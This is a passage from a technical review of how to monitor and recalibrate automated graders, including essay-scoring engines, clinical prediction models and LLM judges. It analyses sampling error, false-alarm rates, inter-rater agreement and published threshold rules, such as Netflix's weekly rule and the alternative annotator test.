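A comparison with human raters can mislead if human–human agreement is overestimated. The responses first supplied for refitting were mostly ones on which two raters had agreed, which made that agreement look too high. Good models might have failed against the inflated figure. For short answers, the agency took the figure from the full random sample instead.

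Results for the whole population can hide problems in a group. Every item passed overall in the Texas Education Agency's check, but when the agency applied the limits to groups of students, one two-point item missed the exact-agreement limit for boys, and one missed it for students still learning English.

Agreement was much lower on the low-confidence responses, as expected from the routing rule. For short answers, engine–human agreement averaged 72.5% and human–human agreement 78.9%, and ten of the 16 items exceeded the 5.25-point limit. These results were not a reason to refit the engine, because human scores replaced the engine's on all of these responses. Including escalated cases in the sample for a recalibration trigger would make a judge look worse than it is. One of the other routing rules may have been unnecessary, because people gave a zero to 97–100% of the responses flagged for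 unfamiliar words. The agency is considering no longer sending those responses to raters.

Staff reviewed reports on routing and agreement every day during the test, but Texas changed its models on a schedule rather than waiting for an item to fail. Cambium refitted all the models a few days after testing ended, even those that had performed well, to match how students wrote and how raters scored that year. It then rescored every response. The agreement limits determined whether the new models were acceptable.

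Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for an engine that complements human scoring, but most Texas responses received no human score. An error that a second reader might have caught on the GRE could therefore reach a Texas student's result. Human scoring of the random sample can show that such errors occur, but it corrects only the sampled responses.

### Monitoring raters as well as the engine

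A growing gap between machine and human scores doesn't show which of them has changed. Human raters can become stricter or more lenient, and individual raters can be inconsistent. ETS calls raters' tendency to apply scoring criteria inconsistently over time "rater drift". In *Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System*, Wang and von Davier (2014) proposed and investigated several methods for monitoring both human and machine scores. They wanted testing programmes to have a consistent way to detect and correct changes over time in how severely essays were scored.

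The essays can change too. ETS found that e-rater scored AI-generated essays higher than human raters did. ETS had trained the engine on essays written by people, where strong language usually goes with strong writing overall, but AI-generated essays can have excellent language and a weak argument. As more candidates use AI, disagreement could rise even if the engine and the raters stay the same. Refitting the engine on recent essays might help, but replacing the raters would not.

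### Updating clinical prediction models

Clinical researchers check a model's calibration, meaning how well its predicted risks match what happens. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 10% risk of death, about 10% of them die. Calibration can worsen as patients and treatments change. In this field, recalibration usually means adjusting the predicted probabilities, and Afrin and Shihab use the word in this sense.

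*Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* used simulations to compare regularly updating a model with leaving it alone. When the event rate stayed constant, updating made calibration worse than leaving the model alone, presumably because each update fitted some random variation in the latest data. When the event rate changed, the calibration of the model left alone worsened at each step, while the updated models stayed closer to ideal calibration.

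Updating when nothing has changed therefore lowers accuracy as well as adding work. An alarm that signals when to update could do better than a fixed schedule if it did not fire in the constant scenario and fired early in the changing one. If it often fired by mistake or fired late, a schedule might be safer.

In the changing scenarios, all the models ranked patients by risk about equally well, with an average C-index of 0.81 in the final period (0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect). A team that monitored only the ranking would have missed the growing error in the predicted risks. Similarly, a team that monitors only the correlation between an LLM judge and human raters can miss growing error in the judge's scores.

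In data from real patients, *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that recalibration with frequent updates worked best. This approach was also the least sensitive to the exact update interval and to how much past data each update used. Frequent updates are worthwhile if risks keep changing, so this result need not contradict the simulation. The study also advises teams to consider how much data they have, how common the event is and what an update costs.

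The amount of data limits how quickly a team can respond to changes. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, which studied hospitalized COVID-19 patients, explains that a shorter window of recent cases reflects changes sooner but may contain too few patients to fit a model. The researchers chose a window of the latest 2,000 patients.

In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, researchers trained models on surgical cases from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then monitored and updated them on cases from 2014 to 2023. They decided when to update from the models' performance across all patients, which they describe as current practice. Their main concern was "fairness drift", a change over time in how fair a model is to different groups. An alarm based on the whole population can miss this drift, just as the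 two failures among groups of students in Texas did not show in the overall results.

### What carries over to LLM judges

The practice of checking several measures at once carries over well. The lenient judge in the earlier example passes 85% of items where humans pass 80%. This is a difference of 0.13 standard deviations, so the judge would meet the 0.15 limit on mean scores even though it misses half of the bad items. Its kappa of 0.48 would fail the 0.70 limit. (With only two possible verdicts, weighted kappa is the same as ordinary kappa.)

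The 0.70 threshold itself transfers less well to LLM judges. On the one-point items in Texas, between 35% and 65% of students earned the point, so neither score dominated. LLM judges often grade products that pass most of the time, and that imbalance is enough to put the symmetric judge from the same example below 0.70. A team that applied the essay-scoring threshold might recalibrate this judge only because the team's product had improved.

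Few teams have as much data as testing companies collect. Texas had at least 6,000 double-scored responses for each short-answer item, whereas Chrome for Developers suggests 30 to 50 labelled items for testing a judge. At 85% agreement, a sample of 50 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so it can't reliably show whether a judge is within a 5.25-point limit. Hospitals usually record whether a patient died, which gives clinical teams an outcome that doesn't depend on a rater's opinion. For an LLM judge, people have to produce each label, and they may change how they read the rubric.

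Texas could also refit its engine and rescore every response before reporting the results. A developer comparing two chatbots can do the same if it has stored their answers. But when the judge controls what users see, recalibrating it can't change what they have already seen, so waiting for a yearly update would be much riskier.

Finally, the owner of an essay engine knows when it changes. Texas kept its rubrics stable during the test, and Cambium decided when to refit the models, so a sudden fall in agreement between refits would have suggested a change in the students or the raters. An LLM judge often runs on another company's model, and the provider may update it without changing the model's name or telling the team, so the team can't always follow the advice to recheck a judge after every model update.

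## How often a fixed threshold fires by chance or misses a change

A team with a fixed threshold compares it with the disagreement rate in a sample. That rate varies between samples even when the judge, the raters and the product stay the same, and it varies a lot at the sample sizes teams commonly use.

### One check on 50 items

Suppose a team labels 50 randomly chosen items and recalibrates if the judge and the humans disagree on more than 15% of them. Since 15% of 50 is 7.5, the trigger fires at 8 disagreements. Let *p* be the true disagreement rate, meaning the rate over all the items the judge grades. If the sampled items are independent of each other, the chance of exactly *k* disagreements among *n* items follows the binomial distribution:

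P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Adding up P(8), P(9) and so on to P(50) gives the chance that the trigger fires.

If the true disagreement rate is 10%, well below the threshold, the trigger fires on 12% of checks. If the true rate is 20%, it fires on 81% of checks and misses the problem on the other 19%. If the true rate is exactly 15%, it fires on slightly under half of checks.

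In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used simulations to compare ways of computing confidence intervals from 15 to 100 items. For a single pass/fail rate, he recommends the Wilson interval, a standard formula that works well on small samples. He warns against bootstrap intervals, which resample the same data and were usually too narrow. If a team finds 8 disagreements in 50 items, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 8% to 29%, so the result is consistent with a true disagreement rate well below the limit or nearly twice it.

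Published checks of LLM judges are often about this small. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) checked its judge on 60 turns of conversation and found 84% agreement on one of three criteria, which gives an interval of roughly 9% to 27% for the disagreement rate. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, used 300 items and found about 7% disagreement, with an interval of 5% to 11%, which rules out a rate of 15%. Kim (2026) observes in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that researchers don't usually justify the size of these samples and often pick the items for convenience, in which case the binomial calculation doesn't apply.

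### Twelve checks a year

Even a false alarm rate of 12% per check adds up for a team that checks every month. If each check has a false alarm rate *f* and uses a fresh sample, the chance of at least one false alarm in *m* checks is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ. For twelve checks on 50 items this is 79%, so the team will probably recalibrate an unchanged judge at least once a year. Li and colleagues use the same formula to calculate that if three judges in a chain each make errors 15% of the time, at least one is wrong in 39% of cases.

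The table shows the effect of sample size. "False alarm" means the threshold fires when the true disagreement rate is steady at 10%, and "missed" means it doesn't fire when the true rate is 20%.

| Items per monthly check | Fires at | False alarm, one check | At least one false alarm in 12 checks | Missed, one check | Items labelled per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 or more | 12% | 79% | 19% | 600 |
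| 100 | 16 or more | 4% | 39% | 13% | 1,200 |
| 300 | 46 or more | 0.2% | 3% | 2% | 3,600 |

Checking more often makes false alarms more likely. Even with 300 items per check, weekly checks would give a 12% chance of a false alarm within a year. Testing after every new item increases the risk further. In *Who Drifted*, a rolling test used this way raised false alarms on most streams in which nothing had changed, though some other tests stay valid under continuous checking.

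Checking several measures at once also raises the chance of a false alarm. At Netflix, Kong and colleagues track three measures for each of their three judges, on the whole weekly sample and again on newly added titles, which makes up to 18 comparisons a week. If each comparison had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 17% of weeks would have at least one. The comparisons overlap, so the real figure would be lower.

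Repeating the check also helps catch real changes. One check on 50 items misses a rise to 20% about 19% of the time, but two checks in a row both miss it less than 4% of the time. For a team that checks monthly and can accept a month's delay, false alarms are therefore a much bigger concern than missed changes of this size.

### Three repairs

The simplest fix is to label more items. Going from 50 to 300 items a month nearly eliminates both kinds of error, but costs six times as much. A team can also get larger samples by checking less often. If it pools three months of labels and checks 150 items each quarter, it still labels 600 a year, but the chance of a false alarm during the year drops from 79% to 10%, and a check misses a rise to 20% only 6% of the time. However, a judge that gets worse just after a check can go unnoticed for three months, and if it gets worse halfway through a quarter,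 the items from before the change make it look smaller.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to draw a second sample before recalibrating. The team labels 50 items and, if it finds 8 or more disagreements, labels 50 new ones and recalibrates only if those also contain 8 or more. This reduces the yearly chance of a false alarm to 16% and adds only about 70 labels a year while the judge doesn't need recalibration. But when the judge's true disagreement rate is 20%, the rule misses it 34% of the time, because both samples must reach the threshold.

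Quality inspectors use a better version called double sampling. SAS's *Types of Sampling Plans* explains that inspectors accept a clearly good first sample, reject a clearly bad one, and take a second sample only if the first falls in between. For the judge, the team could do nothing at 5 or fewer disagreements in 50 and recalibrate at 11 or more. With 6 to 10, it would label 50 more items and recalibrate if total disagreements across all 100 reached 16. The error rates are almost the same as for a single sample of 100, but the team needs only 69 labels a month on average when the judge is healthy. CQE Academy's *Acceptance Sampling Pareto* (2019) notes that a single sample is the easiest plan to run but needs the most items on average. Double sampling also requires raters who are available at short notice.

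The third repair is to recalibrate only when the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is above the 15% threshold. With 50 items, this takes at least 13 disagreements, or 26%. False alarms almost disappear, but the rule misses a true disagreement rate of 20% on 81% of checks, and it is more likely than not to miss it on three monthly checks in a row. With 300 items, it still misses that rate on 36% of checks.

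| Rule | At least one false alarm in a year | Missed, one check | Items labelled per year, healthy judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 monthly, no repair | 79% | 19% | 600 |
| 150 quarterly | 10% | 6% | 600 |
| 50 monthly, confirmed by 50 more | 16% | 34% | about 670 |
| Double sampling, 50 and then 50 | 39% | 14% | about 825 |
| 50 monthly, lower bound above 15% | 1% | 81% | 600 |
| 300 monthly | 3% | 2% | 3,600 |

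The confidence bound performs badly here because it requires strong evidence that the judge is over the limit. A team could instead require strong evidence that the judge is under it, and recalibrate unless the upper end of the interval is below 15%. With 50 items, 3 disagreements would then be enough to trigger recalibration, and a judge with a true disagreement rate of 10% would trigger it on 89% of checks. Neither rule distinguishes a true rate of 10% from one of 20% well on small samples.

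Factories often use a related tool, the p-chart, which sets its limit from the normal rate instead of from a fixed threshold. According to NCSS's *P Charts*, the upper limit is

*p* + *m* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the normal rate and *m* is usually 3, to keep false alarms rare. For a judge that normally disagrees with humans on 10% of items, the limit is 22.7% with 50 items, 19% with 100 and 15.2% with 300. A 15% threshold is thus about right for this judge if the team labels 300 items, and much too tight if it labels 50. Li and colleagues also recommend process-control methods of this kind for monitoring a judge.

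### Fail-recall when failures are rare

All these figures are for overall disagreement, which uses every labelled item. Fail-recall, the share of human-failed items that the judge catches, uses only the items that humans failed, so the formulas of Lee and colleagues count human-passed and human-failed labels separately.

*CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write bug-finding programs, used Claude Opus 5 as its judge. In one set of 100 items, the judge disagreed with the majority of human raters on 5, a rate with a Wilson interval of 2% to 11%. The humans gave the less common label to only 23 items, and the judge identified 21 of them. Its recall on that label is 91%, with a wider interval of 73% to 98% because it is based on fewer items.

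To measure a fail-recall of about 85% to within 10 percentage points, a team needs roughly 49 items that humans failed. If humans fail 20% of the product's output, getting that many takes a random sample of about 245 items. At a failure rate of 5% it takes about 980, and at 1% about 4,900. Measuring an overall disagreement rate of 15% with the same precision takes 49 items in total. A random sample of 50 items from a product with a 5% failure rate has an 8% chance of containing no failures.

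The overall disagreement rate is a poor substitute. If a model update turned the symmetric judge from the earlier example into the lenient one, disagreement on such a product would fall from 15% to 8%, but the share of bad items the judge passes would rise from 15% to 50%.

A team can find more failures by labeling more of the items that the judge failed. Suppose the symmetric judge grades 10,000 items, of which humans would fail 500. The judge fails 425 of those and 1,425 items that humans would pass. The team can label 400 items at random, or 200 from the 1,850 that the judge failed and 200 from the 8,150 that it passed. The table gives the expected results.

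| | 400 at random | 200 judge-failed, 200 judge-passed |
|---|---|---|
| Human-failed items found | 20 | 48 |
| Disagreement rate, unweighted | 15% | 39% |
| Disagreement rate, reweighted | 15% (±3.5 points) | 15% (±1.5 points) |
| Fail-recall, unweighted | 85% | 96% |
| Fail-recall, reweighted | 85% (±16 points) | 85% (±19 points) |

Without reweighting, both figures in the right-hand column are badly wrong, and a 15% trigger would fire immediately. Reweighting weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a judge-failed item here counts as about 9 items and a judge-passed item as about 41. Kim points out that the team knows the selection chances exactly because it set them.

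After reweighting, the split sample gives a far more precise disagreement rate, because nearly all of this judge's disagreements are good items that it rejected. It doesn't improve the estimate of fail-recall, because the failures that the judge missed are among the items it passed, and the split sample contains only about two of them, each with a weight of 41. Oversampling helps more with the lenient judge, which fails only about 8% of items. Taking a fifth of the 400 labels from the items it fails would narrow the margin on fail-recall from about 22 points to 18.

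A bigger improvement requires some indication of which passed items are doubtful. *Metric Match* (2026) describes a line of research that selects items by how much each is expected to add to the uncertainty of the result. Suppose 60 of the symmetric judge's 75 missed failures were among the least confident tenth of its passes. If the team divided its labels well between that tenth and the rest, 400 labels would measure fail-recall about as precisely as 760 random ones. The gains can also be small. In Kim's calculations of how to divide human reviews between two groups of items, the best split saved up to 12.9% of the reviews when the judge was much more reliable on one group, but barely 2% when the gap was moderate.

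*AMLworld-Compact* (2026), which tests whether language models can spot money laundering, avoids the difficulty by keeping every illicit transaction and sampling only the legal ones. This is possible because the data already show which transactions are illicit. A team checking a judge doesn't know which items human raters would fail until the raters have labelled them.

Oversampling the items that the judge fails also requires the judge to fail some. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a production agent that handles transactions, the judge flagged no turns as failures in a batch of 100 rounds, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The team could have found those defects only by reading items that the judge had passed.

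### Publishing the threshold with its error rates

Defenders of fixed thresholds can blame these faults on the sampling plan rather than the threshold. Industrial inspection has used fixed limits for decades, always with a specified sample size. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* defines a plan as the number of items to inspect and the maximum number of defects allowed. An operating characteristic curve then shows the chance of accepting a lot at each defect rate. A US regulation on inspecting containers, reproduced by CustomsMobile, includes these curves with its plans. In one of its double-sampling examples, the inspector checks 228 containers and, if the result is unclear, 288 more, then accepts the lot if there are 3 or fewer defects in total and rejects it otherwise.

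A judge threshold could have the same form. For example, a team could label 300 random items a month and recalibrate the judge if it disagrees with the human raters on 46 or more. In any given month, this rule has a 0.2% chance of a false alarm if the true disagreement rate is 10%, and a 2% chance of missing a rise to 20%. Anyone can check such a rule, and it keeps the advantages of committing in advance. A threshold set this way answers the complaint that fixed thresholds fire at random.

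However, the published error rates are correct only for a judge that normally disagrees with humans on 10% of items. If the normal rate on a harder task is 14%, still under the limit, the same plan raises a false alarm on about 28% of checks and almost certainly raises at least one a year. Labelling more items would reduce these false alarms, but telling 14% from 15% reliably takes many thousands of labels per check. The team would do better to raise the threshold for that task. Choosing the new value requires knowing the task's normal disagreement rate, which depends partly on how often human raters disagree with each other.

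## Thresholds set by how much humans disagree with each other

Suppose two careful raters grade the same items pass or fail and differ on 40% of them. A judge has to contradict one rater on each of those items, so its average disagreement with the two is at least 20%, and no recalibration can bring it under a 15% limit. The same limit would be far too loose for a task where the raters differ on only 2% of items.

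An alternative is to require the judge to agree with human raters as well as they agree with each other on the same items. The threshold then reflects the difficulty of the task, and a team can tell whether the labels would be any better if another person had done the grading. However, the threshold is only as good as the raters, and setting it requires more labels.

### How much human agreement varies

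Medical experts often disagree about the quality of an answer, and Li and colleagues cite two benchmarks that measured this. The 0.57 to 0.73 agreement between physicians mentioned earlier comes from HealthBench, which involved 262 physicians. The model agreed with physicians almost as well, at 0.57 to 0.71. MedHELM recruited 49 clinicians from 14 specialties and used the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and near 0 when their scores for the same item are no more alike than scores for different items. It was 0.47 for a jury of LLM judges and 0.43 between clinicians, so a minimum of 0.70 would reject both the jury and the clinicians.

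A judge can exceed such figures, as the jury did, although Li and colleagues describe them as performance ceilings. If the intraclass correlation is treated as an ordinary one, the formula from essay scoring implies that a judge that perfectly predicted the average of many clinicians' scores would have a correlation of about √0.43, or 0.66, with a single clinician. That correlation could fall by a third before it reached the human level of 0.43.

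Agreement varies just as much outside medicine. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) collected ten datasets in which several people labelled each item. Five of the datasets use fixed categories.

| Task | Categories | Annotators | Human–human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in restaurant reviews | 3 | Crowd workers | 14% |
| How climate articles frame their story | 3 | Trained | 21% |
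| Emotional support in replies to queer teenagers | 5 | Experts | 31% |
| Better of two chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) | 3 | Experts | 34% |
| Relationship between two words | 16 | Crowd workers | 67% |

Only the restaurant annotators would meet a 15% limit. Expertise doesn't explain the differences, since crowd workers had both the lowest and the highest disagreement. The type of question and the number of categories matter more here.

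### Netflix's weekly rule

Kong and colleagues turned the comparison with humans into a recalibration trigger. Each week during the test, the Netflix team followed these steps:

1. Draw about 300 texts, in fixed proportions, from those that the judge passed at once, passed after revision, or rejected for good. Favour newly added titles, where drift is most likely.
2. Have at least three raters label each text, and take the majority label as the reference.
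3. Score the judge against the reference on fail-recall, pass-recall and the share of human-failed texts that it fails for the same reason as the humans.
4. Score each rater against the same reference.
5. For each measure, calculate the mean and standard deviation of the raters' scores, and raise an alert if the judge is more than two standard deviations below the mean.
6. Repeat the comparison on the newly added titles alone.

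An alert on any measure starts a new round of rubric tuning. The lowest score that the judge can have without an alert is

floor = mean of raters' scores − 2 × standard deviation of raters' scores.

Suppose three raters have fail-recalls of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.84. Their mean is 0.88 and their sample standard deviation is 0.04, so the floor, two standard deviations below the mean, is 0.80. Raters at 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.10, which gives a floor of 0.60.

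A judge with a fail-recall of 0.65 would trigger an alert with the first panel but not with the second, although it passes 35% of the bad texts in both cases. The floors also depend on the formula for the standard deviation. Dividing by the number of raters, here three, would raise them to 0.81 and 0.64. Kong and colleagues don't specify which formula they use.

### Problems with the floor

One careless rater is enough to lower the floor, by both reducing the mean and increasing the standard deviation. If the third rater in the first panel scored 0.60 instead of 0.84, the floor would fall from 0.80 to 0.45. A judge at 0.50 would then cause no alert, although it would miss half of the bad texts and do worse than even the careless rater.

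With three raters, a floor set two standard deviations below the average rater is always below the worst rater, unless all three have the same score. This is because the lowest of three scores can't be more than 1.15 standard deviations below their mean. The judge must therefore do worse than the worst rater by some margin before anyone is alerted. A panel needs at least six members before any of them could fall below its own floor.

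That margin is also very uncertain, because three scores are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably. If raters' scores follow a normal distribution, the estimate from three of them can easily be anywhere from a sixth of the true value to almost twice it. For a pool of raters with a true mean of 0.88 and a true standard deviation of 0.04, this error alone could put the floor anywhere between 0.73 and 0.87. A judge that behaved just like another rater from the pool would fall below the floor on 2.3% of comparisons if the team knew the true mean and standard deviation, but on about 11% if the team estimated both from three raters.

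Fail-recall adds another source of noise because it uses only the texts that humans failed. Suppose three equally good raters each catch 88% of those texts. A typical floor would be 0.84 with 300 failed texts, 0.75 with 30, and 0.66 with 10, because chance alone spreads the raters' scores further apart when there are fewer texts. The rule is therefore most lenient where there is the least data, which probably includes the newly added titles that the team most wants to watch.

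The moving floor falls on harder texts mainly because the raters' mean score falls. Kong and colleagues defend it on different grounds, arguing that a harder sample makes raters disagree more and so widens the band. But the band's width depends on the standard deviation of the raters' scores, and equally good raters can disagree on many texts while having similar scores. For example, suppose three raters are each right 85% of the time and make errors independently. On 300 texts, each agrees with the majority about 87% of the time, and a typical floor for that agreement rate is 0.83. If the texts are harder and each rater is right only 75% of the time, the floor falls to 0.76, but the band barely widens and most of the fall comes from the lower mean.

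Comparing against the majority label is biased against the judge, because each rater helps decide the majority and the judge doesn't. In the easier version of the example, a rater is in the minority only when both of the others vote the other way, which happens on 13% of texts. A judge that is also right 85% of the time disagrees with the majority on 19%, so its agreement rate is 81%, below the typical floor of 83%. It would trigger an alert on roughly four out of five weekly samples despite being as accurate as the raters. Alerts would be rarer in practice, because raters differ in quality, which lowers the floor, and because judges and raters tend to make mistakes on the same texts. A fairer comparison would score each rater only against the other raters.

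The sampling method could have the opposite effect on fail-recall. As in the earlier split-sample example, drawing extra texts that the judge rejected inflates its fail-recall unless the team reweights the results. The raters' scores would change much less, so the comparison would favor the judge. Kong and colleagues don't give the sampling proportions or mention reweighting.

The five-week trial produced no alerts in up to 90 comparisons. This could mean that the judges were clearly better than the average rater, or that the bands were wide. The judges' scores and the floors would easily show which, but the paper reports neither. The result also doesn't show whether the rule can catch real drift. Netflix could learn more by rerunning its stored samples with a deliberately weakened judge, much as ETS biased its essay engine, and counting the weeks until the first alert.

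Some of these problems have simple fixes. Pooling the differences between raters over ten weeks would usually bring the estimated standard deviation within about 30% of its true value, and the mean could still change weekly. The team could also set an absolute minimum, such as a fail-recall of 0.75, that applies however poor the panel is. Or it could ignore the comparison in any week when agreement between raters falls below a limit, such as the kappa of 0.61 that Chrome for Developers requires between experts. The last two fixes use a fixed threshold again, but only as a safeguard.

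### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues designed a test of whether an LLM can replace a human annotator. It needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items. The test compares each annotator only with the others, so an annotator's own vote doesn't inflate their agreement score.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time. For each item, it finds the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label as the judge, and the share who chose the same label as the excluded annotator. Whichever is higher wins the item, and a tie counts as a win for both. The judge's advantage probability, ρ_judge, is the share of items that it wins or ties, and ρ_human is the same for the excluded annotator. The two hypotheses are:

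- Null hypothesis: ρ_judge ≤ ρ_human − ε
- Alternative: ρ_judge > ρ_human − ε

Here ε is an allowance for the money and effort that the judge saves. The null hypothesis is tested with a paired t-test, corrected for multiple comparisons. The winning rate is the share of annotators for whom the null hypothesis is rejected. The judge passes if its winning rate is at least 0.5, so it must beat at least two annotators on a panel of three.

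Suppose that on 100 items the judge matches the remaining annotators better on 10, the excluded annotator does so on 18, and the two tie on 72. Then ρ_judge is 0.82 and ρ_human is 0.90. With an allowance of 0.2, the p-value is about 0.01, and if all three comparisons give this result, the judge passes with a winning rate of 1. With an allowance of 0.1, the p-value is about 0.35 and the judge fails. Passing therefore doesn't show that the judge is as good as a person, since the excluded annotator did better on almost twice as many items in this example.

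The size of the allowance often determines whether a judge passes. When Calderon and colleagues analyzed four models, they found that with an allowance above 0.3, almost all passed on almost every dataset, and with an allowance below 0.05, almost all failed. They suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts cost more and are more reliable. A team that follows this advice gives the judge the most leeway on tasks that need experts, which are often the ones where mistakes are most serious. However, Calderon and colleagues also note that the consequences of mistakes can affect the choice, and that high-stakes uses can require a higher winning rate.

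The test can give different results than a fixed threshold would. GPT-4o matched the majority of annotators on only 38% of the word-relationship items but passed, because the annotators rarely agreed with each other either. On MT-Bench, it matched the majority 68% of the time but failed, even with a larger allowance.

Weak annotators are a problem for this test too. Inconsistent labels add noise, which usually makes the test harder to pass, but a judge can also pass because the annotators are bad at the task. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree and, if agreement is low, to use a smaller allowance and more items.

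*STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a very subjective task. 288 people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, and pairs of people agreed only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. The judge, GPT-5-mini, matched the majority on 72% of the argument pairs, and its advantage probability was 0.841. Ties inflate the advantage probability. If every pair of arguments divided people to the same degree, a judge that flipped a coin would have an advantage probability of about 0.66, because it would side with the majority half the time and, when it didn't, would often tie with a person who was also in the minority.

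Ties also help a judge that gives nearly everything the same score. On one measure of summary quality, 89% of the majority scores were 5 out of 5, and Calderon and colleagues point out that a judge could pass by always answering 5. They suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels. Without this weighting, a team whose product nearly always passes could approve the "lazy judge" described earlier.

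### The z-score in *Judge's Verdict*

*Judge's Verdict* also compares judges with a panel, using 1,994 answers that three experts had scored. After checking correlation, it calculates Cohen's kappa for each pair of raters and then

z = (judge's average kappa with the humans − mean human kappa) / standard deviation of the human kappas.

A judge with a z between −1 and 1 counts as "human-like". One above 1 is "super-consistent" because it agrees with the humans more than they agree with each other. Both groups pass the benchmark, and judges below −1 fail. The benchmark leaves open whether super-consistent judges are more reliable or just ignore subtleties on which people reasonably differ.

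The number of judges that qualify depends considerably on the cut-off. The benchmark required judges to be no more than one standard deviation below the human mean, and 27 of the 54 qualified. If the limit were 0.5 standard deviations, 18 would qualify, and if it were two, as at Netflix, 33 would.

As at Netflix, the standard deviation comes from just three numbers, here the kappas of the three pairs of experts. The paper also gives a fixed human average of 0.801, but explains that the human figures change depending on which judge is in the group. For example, a judge with a kappa of 0.780 has a z of −0.04, which implies a human mean of about 0.78. As a result, Qwen2.5-32B passes with a kappa of 0.753 while Mixtral-8x7B fails with 0.754, a decision a team would have trouble explaining to anyone who had to act on it.

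### Using an admission test as a recurring trigger

Calderon et al. and *Judge's Verdict* both propose rules for deciding whether to start using a judge. Running such a rule every month changes what a failure means.

Under the alternative annotator test, a judge fails unless the data show that it is good enough. This is sensible before deployment, when a small sample should count against the judge. In monthly use, a failure can mean either that the judge got worse or that the team labelled too few items. If the judge in the worked example has a true gap of 0.08 to each annotator, well within the allowance of 0.2, then at the usual 5% significance level it would pass a single comparison on about half of all samples of 50 items, 74% of samples of 100 and 99% of samples of 300. A team that checked 50 items a month and recalibrated after every failure would change a sound judge about every second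 month.

Reversing the hypotheses, so that the team recalibrates only if the gap is significantly larger than the allowance, would prevent most of these false alarms. But the team would also miss many real declines. If the gap grew from 0.08 to 0.30, a single comparison on 50 items would detect it less than a third of the time, and one on 300 items about 89% of the time. This is the same trade-off as with a confidence bound on a fixed threshold, except that each item now needs three labels.

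The winning rate is a poor metric to track over time. With three annotators it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so one borderline comparison can turn a pass into a failure. It also tends to rise with the number of items, even if the judge stays the same. The average advantage probability doesn't have this problem, and Calderon and colleagues recommend it for comparing judges. It would also be better for monitoring, as long as the team keeps the same annotators. The test corrects for making comparisons with several annotators within one check, but not for running twelve checks a year.

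The z-score has similar problems. With 100 items instead of 1,994, the sampling error in each kappa would be about 4.5 times as large. That would make the judge's kappa less certain and usually increase the standard deviation in the denominator, so the same fall in kappa would produce a smaller change in z. The z-score can also rise when the judge has got worse, if the humans' agreement with each other has fallen even further. A team using z as a trigger should record the judge's kappa and the human kappa separately. It also needs to decide how to respond to a z above 1, which is not by itself a reason to recalibrate.

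### Items with more than one defensible label

All of these rules compare how much judges and humans disagree, but the same amount of disagreement can involve very different items. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to judge whether a chatbot kept, softened, dropped or replaced its original claim after a user challenged it. The judge's kappa with a human expert was 0.52, compared with 0.54 between two experts, so the judge seemed about as good as a second expert. But on the items where both experts agreed, the judge gave the same label only 44.9% of the time.

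Part of the explanation is that the two kappas come from different samples. The judge's kappa covers 320 responses, but the second expert labelled only 100 of them. The experts agreed on 69 of those 100, and the judge matched them on 31 of the 69. Even if the judge matched the first expert on all 31 responses where the experts disagreed, its agreement with that expert on the 100 responses would be only 62%, compared with 70.9% on the full sample. A comparison of judge–human and human–human disagreement should use the same items for both figures.

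Most of the difficulty came from judging how far a claim had changed. When Alnasser and colleagues merged the four labels into two, claim kept and claim dropped, the judge matched the experts' shared label 85.2% of the time. If the team only needs to know whether a chatbot gave in, the judge may already be good enough, and merging labels would be better than recalibrating it.

Some items have more than one defensible label, and a majority vote hides this. Suppose a sample has 100 items, of which 70 are clear and 30 could reasonably pass or fail, and the raters split two to one on each of the 30. One judge gets every clear item right but disagrees with the majority on 15 of the others. Another agrees with the majority on all 30 but gets 15 clear items wrong. Both disagree with the majority on 15% of items, although only the second made real errors. Comparing their rates with the average rater's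 10% wouldn't distinguish the two judges either.

Guerdan and colleagues (2025) examine how to check LLM judges on items like these. One approach is to have raters mark every label they would accept, not just one. The judge is then wrong only if it gives a label outside that set. Accepting any label that at least one rater chose would take less work, but a careless rater could then make almost any verdict count as correct.

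A label that only a few raters chose can also be the most important one. Calderon and colleagues note that in hate speech detection, the one annotator who recognises an offensive message is often from an underrepresented group. They suggest giving extra weight to such labels or to particular annotators. If the judge controls what users see, a team could go further and fail any item that a rater has good reason to reject.

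Teams that collect three labels per item can also measure the judge's disagreement separately on items where all three raters agree. In the earlier example, where raters are independently right 85% of the time, they agree unanimously on 62% of items, and their shared label is correct on more than 99% of those. A judge that differs from all three is almost certainly wrong. On divided items, the majority is right only 85% of the time, so disagreeing with it is much weaker evidence against the judge. A recalibration trigger based on unanimous items would respond mainly to clear errors, but it would need a larger sample and could miss a judge that had become worse only on difficult cases.

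## Detecting a change in the judge and identifying its source

The thresholds described so far apply to how well a judge agrees with people at one moment. Another approach is to compare the judge's current scores with its earlier ones. When the team approves the judge, it records how the judge scores a set of items, and it recalibrates only if there is statistically sound evidence that the scoring has changed since then. A difficult task doesn't trigger recalibration by itself, because the recorded scores already reflect the difficulty.

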